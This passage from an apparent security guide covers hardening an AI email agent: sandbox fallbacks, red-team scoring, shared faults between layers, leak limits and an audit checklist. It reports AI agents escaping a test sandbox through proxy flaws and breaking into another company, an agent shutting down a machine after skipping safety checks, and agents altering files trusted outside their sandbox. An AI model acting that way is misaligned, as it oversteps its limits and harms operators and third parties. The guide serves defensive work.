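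These tests need switches that turn layers off, and someone may leave one in the wrong position. The switches should be in a file that exists only in the test copy, and the live broker should exit at startup if it finds that file.

### What happens when a control is missing

GitLab, whose software stores code and runs automated jobs on it, offers coding agents that work in those jobs. A sandbox limits the files and websites the agents can reach. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job runs without the sandbox if the sandbox program is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs. A warning appears in the job's log, but the network rules no longer apply, and the agent can contact anything the machine can. The documentation calls this "graceful fallback". GitLab acknowledges in a separate guide to checking the sandbox that "a flow [one run of an agent] can run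 fine and still be unprotected".

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead, but an administrator or group owner has to turn it on. The setting checks only that a command named `srt` exists. A project that supplies its own software image decides what that command does, so an empty program with that name might pass the check. GitLab also recommends a firewall around the machine, which keeps working whether or not the sandbox starts.

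The accounts launcher should test the protection before each session. It can run a small program in the new container that tries to connect to a test address, and refuse to start the session if the connection succeeds.

When a layer that fails closed breaks, the agent stops working. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident in June in which projects with the default settings couldn't start their agents when the sandbox was active, because the sandbox's network proxy didn't support a type of connection that the agents had begun to use. A software team might lose a day's work in such an outage, but the accounts office would have 30 replies to write by hand, which it can manage.

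Tracekit Box has a separate test for this, which checks that its control program refuses to start without a signer. An operator can override the refusal with an option that prints a warning but keeps no record, so an owner should check that nobody has used it.

A control can also fail when the data it depends on is unavailable. Microsoft had told its agent to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent compared the situation with an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. In the accounts build, the tester can remove the controls and their data one at a time.

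| What the tester removes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The seccomp or Landlock rules | The launcher starts no session |
| The broker | The session ends and the email waits for staff |
| The log server | The broker stops sending |
| The connection to the accounting system | Template replies wait |
| The list of regular correspondents | The broker treats every recipient as new |
| The stored message counts | The broker treats the quotas as used up |

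The last two rows are easy to get wrong. Many programs read a missing list as "no restrictions" and a missing count as zero.

### What a red-team score adds

In a model-based red-team test, one model writes attacks and another judges whether they worked on the agent. The resulting score gives some indication of how often an attacker might take over a session, but little indication of how much he could then do. If the agent's model resists most attacks, the test can also miss faults in the broker. When 2% of 1,000 attacks get past the model, only 20 hostile requests reach the broker, compared with all 1,000 when a script replaces the model.

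The score also depends on whether the attacking model can retry. On 96 AgentRedBench scenarios, Dingeto and Leeney found that allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker learn from each verdict added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +21, so there may be no real gain. The score also depends on the judge. In 11 of the 14 cases where the benchmark's two judges disagreed about harm, the second recorded harm where the first had recorded a failed attack. This may make the published rates slightly low.

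A red-team test is still worth running because it can find harmful sequences of permitted actions that nobody thought to put in the script. The tester can then add each one to the script as a permanent check. The score also helps when choosing a model, as long as the same attacker tests all the candidates.

If the session can run code, the company should also consider hiring someone to put a capable agent in the sandbox and tell it to escape. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains how OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July. They found two previously unknown flaws in a package proxy, a server that downloads software for other machines, and took it over in roughly half an hour. A prepared script would not have tested for those flaws. The agents then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so anyone who runs such a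 test needs a machine with no route to the internet and no real credentials.

### When layers fail together

Suppose that three layers each fail to stop 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, one attack in 8,000. Now suppose that a shared fault, present 1% of the time, disables all three at once. With c for the chance of that fault and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the separate failure rates, the total becomes

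c + (1 − c) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

The attacker now gets through about 1% of the time, roughly 81 times as often as before. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change that rate, but halving the chance of the shared fault would nearly halve it.

The percentages are only illustrations, and real ones are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that one layer fails at most 5% of the time, a tester must run 59 randomly chosen attacks without a failure. Showing the combined rate of 0.0125% directly would take about 24,000 attacks. Designers can't test that much, so they multiply the layers' failure rates instead. The result is invalid if they have overlooked a fault that the layers share, and an attacker who knows the design will look for one.

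| Shared fault | What can fail together | A repair |
|---|---|---|
| One host | Sandbox, broker and logs, through one flaw in the kernel | Put the broker and the logs on other machines |
| One administrator | Every rule, through one stolen login | Require a second person for changes, and keep the login's password reset out of the mailbox |
| One proxy | Network rules and credential protection | Add a firewall that the proxy can't change |
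| One policy file | Reading, recipient and sending rules | Let the mail service enforce some limits |

Some of these faults have appeared in real systems. In the July incident, OpenAI's sandbox had no internet access, but the only service on its allowlist, the package proxy, did. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit a GitLab project's agent configuration file affects what runs for every user who later starts an agent there. A setup script in that file runs outside GitLab's sandbox, with the user's access token present.

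GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* records that the sandbox's policy file was once in a folder the agent could write to. Changing the file wouldn't have affected a sandbox that was already running. According to the current documentation, the file is in a folder the agent can't write to.

Files that the session leaves behind can also cause shared faults. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes attacks in which a coding agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw.

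For each attacker goal, the company can list the layers that should stop it, counting those that depend on the same machine, person or file as one. The reading rule and the template rule each passed when tested alone, but the same broker enforces both, so they count as one layer against a bug in the broker. If that layer fails, only the narrow credential and the mail service's own limits remain.

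### How much gets out before the stop

The number of messages an attacker can send through the broker depends on the sending limit and on how quickly someone stops him. Let B be the burst, the number of messages that the broker allows at once, and r the number it allows per hour after that. If detection takes t_d hours and cutting off access takes another t_r, the most he can send is

B + r × (t_d + t_r)

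For a burst of 2 messages and a rate of 12 an hour over a total of 20 minutes, this gives 2 + 12 × ⅓ = 6 messages. The accounts agent's tighter limit of 6 an hour reduces the total to 4.

The time matters more than the burst, especially when the office is empty.

| Time until the stop | 12 an hour | 6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| Overnight, 15 hours | 182 | 92 |
| A weekend, 63 hours | 758 | 380 |

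The simplest fix is to let the broker send messages only during office hours. This would inconvenience the company little because few suppliers expect an answer about an invoice at night. A daily cap of 30 messages would also help.

A delay in stopping an agent can matter much more for reading mail than for sending it. For the first minute, Tracekit Box checks every two seconds whether the signer has ordered a stop, and after that it checks every 15 seconds. In 15 seconds, an agent limited to sending 12 messages an hour would send one-twentieth of a message on average, while an attacker copying 12 messages a second would copy 180.

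In the naive build, one compromised session can read all 40,000 messages. A quota of 50 messages per session, looser than the 20 in the accounts rules, cuts that by a factor of 800. But each hostile email starts a new session with a new quota, so 800 emails would be enough to read everything. The accounts rules prevent this with the daily limit and the restriction to the current sender's mail. If the last 90 days hold 16,200 messages, all from the 60 regular correspondents, each correspondent accounts for an average of 270.

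| Limits in force | One hostile email | 100 in a day | 100 a day for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the naive build) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 50 per session | 50 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| Also 600 a day in total | 50 | 600 | 4,200 |
| Also only the sender's recent mail | 50 | 270 | 270 |

The last row assumes the attacker has taken over one average supplier's email account. An attacker who had taken over three such accounts would find about 810 messages.

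These figures hold only while the broker works. If it fails in 1% of compromises and the attacker then reads everything, the average number of messages read is

0.99 × 270 + 0.01 × 40,000 ≈ 667

The rare failure contributes more to the average than the ordinary case does, which is a reason to encrypt old mail even though the broker already withholds it. If only the last 90 days are readable, the average falls to about 429.

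The attacker can't delete anything through the broker. If he bypasses it with a credential that allows deletion, he can destroy everything in the mailbox, but a nightly backup that he can't reach limits the permanent loss to about a day's mail, or 180 messages.

A message count doesn't measure how much harm each message can do. One live password-reset link can do more harm than 500 receipts, and six messages with false bank details can cost more than six with wrong payment dates. The company should set the limits by count, but it should first remove the most dangerous material from the agent's reach.

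### Which layers to build first

The best order for adding controls depends on the agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* covers coding agents and treats three controls as mandatory: limiting network access, blocking writes to files outside the project, and blocking changes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends but doesn't require keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and giving the sandbox its own kernel. For an agent that can't run code, files matter less and the mailbox credential matters more, because a stolen token gives access to the mail archive from anywhere. The order below starts with the controls that remove the most exposure for the least work. The estimates of the work are rough guesses.

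| | One person | Small firm | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Allow drafts only | Allow drafts only, and remove the code tool | Restrict each agent to named mailboxes |
| Second | Move password resets to another address | Put a narrow token behind a broker | Run brokers with a separate identity for each agent |
| Third | Disconnect browsing and other tools | Add reading and recipient rules, and move password resets | Block forwarding, and compare mail records with broker logs |
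| Fourth | Review connected apps every three months | Close the network, and use plain text | Close networks, and run hostile scripts after every change |
| Later | Keep a separate backup | Add backups, rehearsals and a sandbox for attachments | Add micro-VMs, signed approvals and an outside log witness |
| Running cost | An hour or two every three months | Two small servers and about a day's work a month | A permanent team |
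| Lost functions | Replies while the owner is away | Archive-wide search, formatted mail and supplier portals | Staff can't add tools themselves, and new agents take longer to approve |

One person should start with whatever the vendor's settings allow, and not try to build a broker.

A small firm gets most of the benefit from the first three steps. Before it lets the agent send mail, it should finish the fourth step and test the shutdown. Ready-made software can save some of the work, but it has drawbacks. Strands Box, for example, is free, but it is a developer preview that so far runs only on Macs with Apple chips. Marc Brooker, one of its designers, concedes that it adds complex code that the owner has to trust, and that its rules can be hard to read and write.

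A large organisation can afford all of these layers, but a central broker shared by every department would be a single point of failure for all of them. A separate broker for each department costs more but limits what one break-in can reach. Microsoft lets its own agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletion. This rule is a reasonable starting point for an organisation of any size.

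### A checklist for someone else's deployment

A customer or auditor should ask for a demonstration on the running system, since its settings may differ from those described. In August 2026, Microsoft described a version of its Azure agent whose sandbox blocks outgoing connections by default. June documentation for the same product listed unrestricted network access as the default, although Microsoft recommended that mode only for short-term development and testing without sensitive data. The default may have changed in between, and only checking the setting on the running system would show which one applies.

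Microsoft's engineers published five review questions for agents, and several of the ones below adapt them to a mailbox.

1. What does the credential allow, according to the mail provider's own page? Can code in the session read it?
2. Can the session change its own tools, rules or approval settings, or a file that contains them?
3. If the broker refuses an action, can the session get the same result through another tool, a batch request or a second session?
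4. By which paths can text leave, including images, links, name lookups and the vendor's background services?
5. What happens when someone removes the sandbox, the broker or the log server? Ask the operator to do it in the test copy.
6. What does the agent do when information it needs for a decision is missing or out of date?
7. How many messages could an attacker read, and how many could he send, on a Friday night before anyone stopped him?
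8. Which layers share a machine, an administrator, a proxy or a policy file?
9. For one email that the agent sent last month, can the operator show who or what started the session, which messages it read and who approved the reply?
10. When did someone last revoke a token as a test, and how long did the old access token keep working?
11. When did the hostile script last run, and has anyone changed the software or the rules since?
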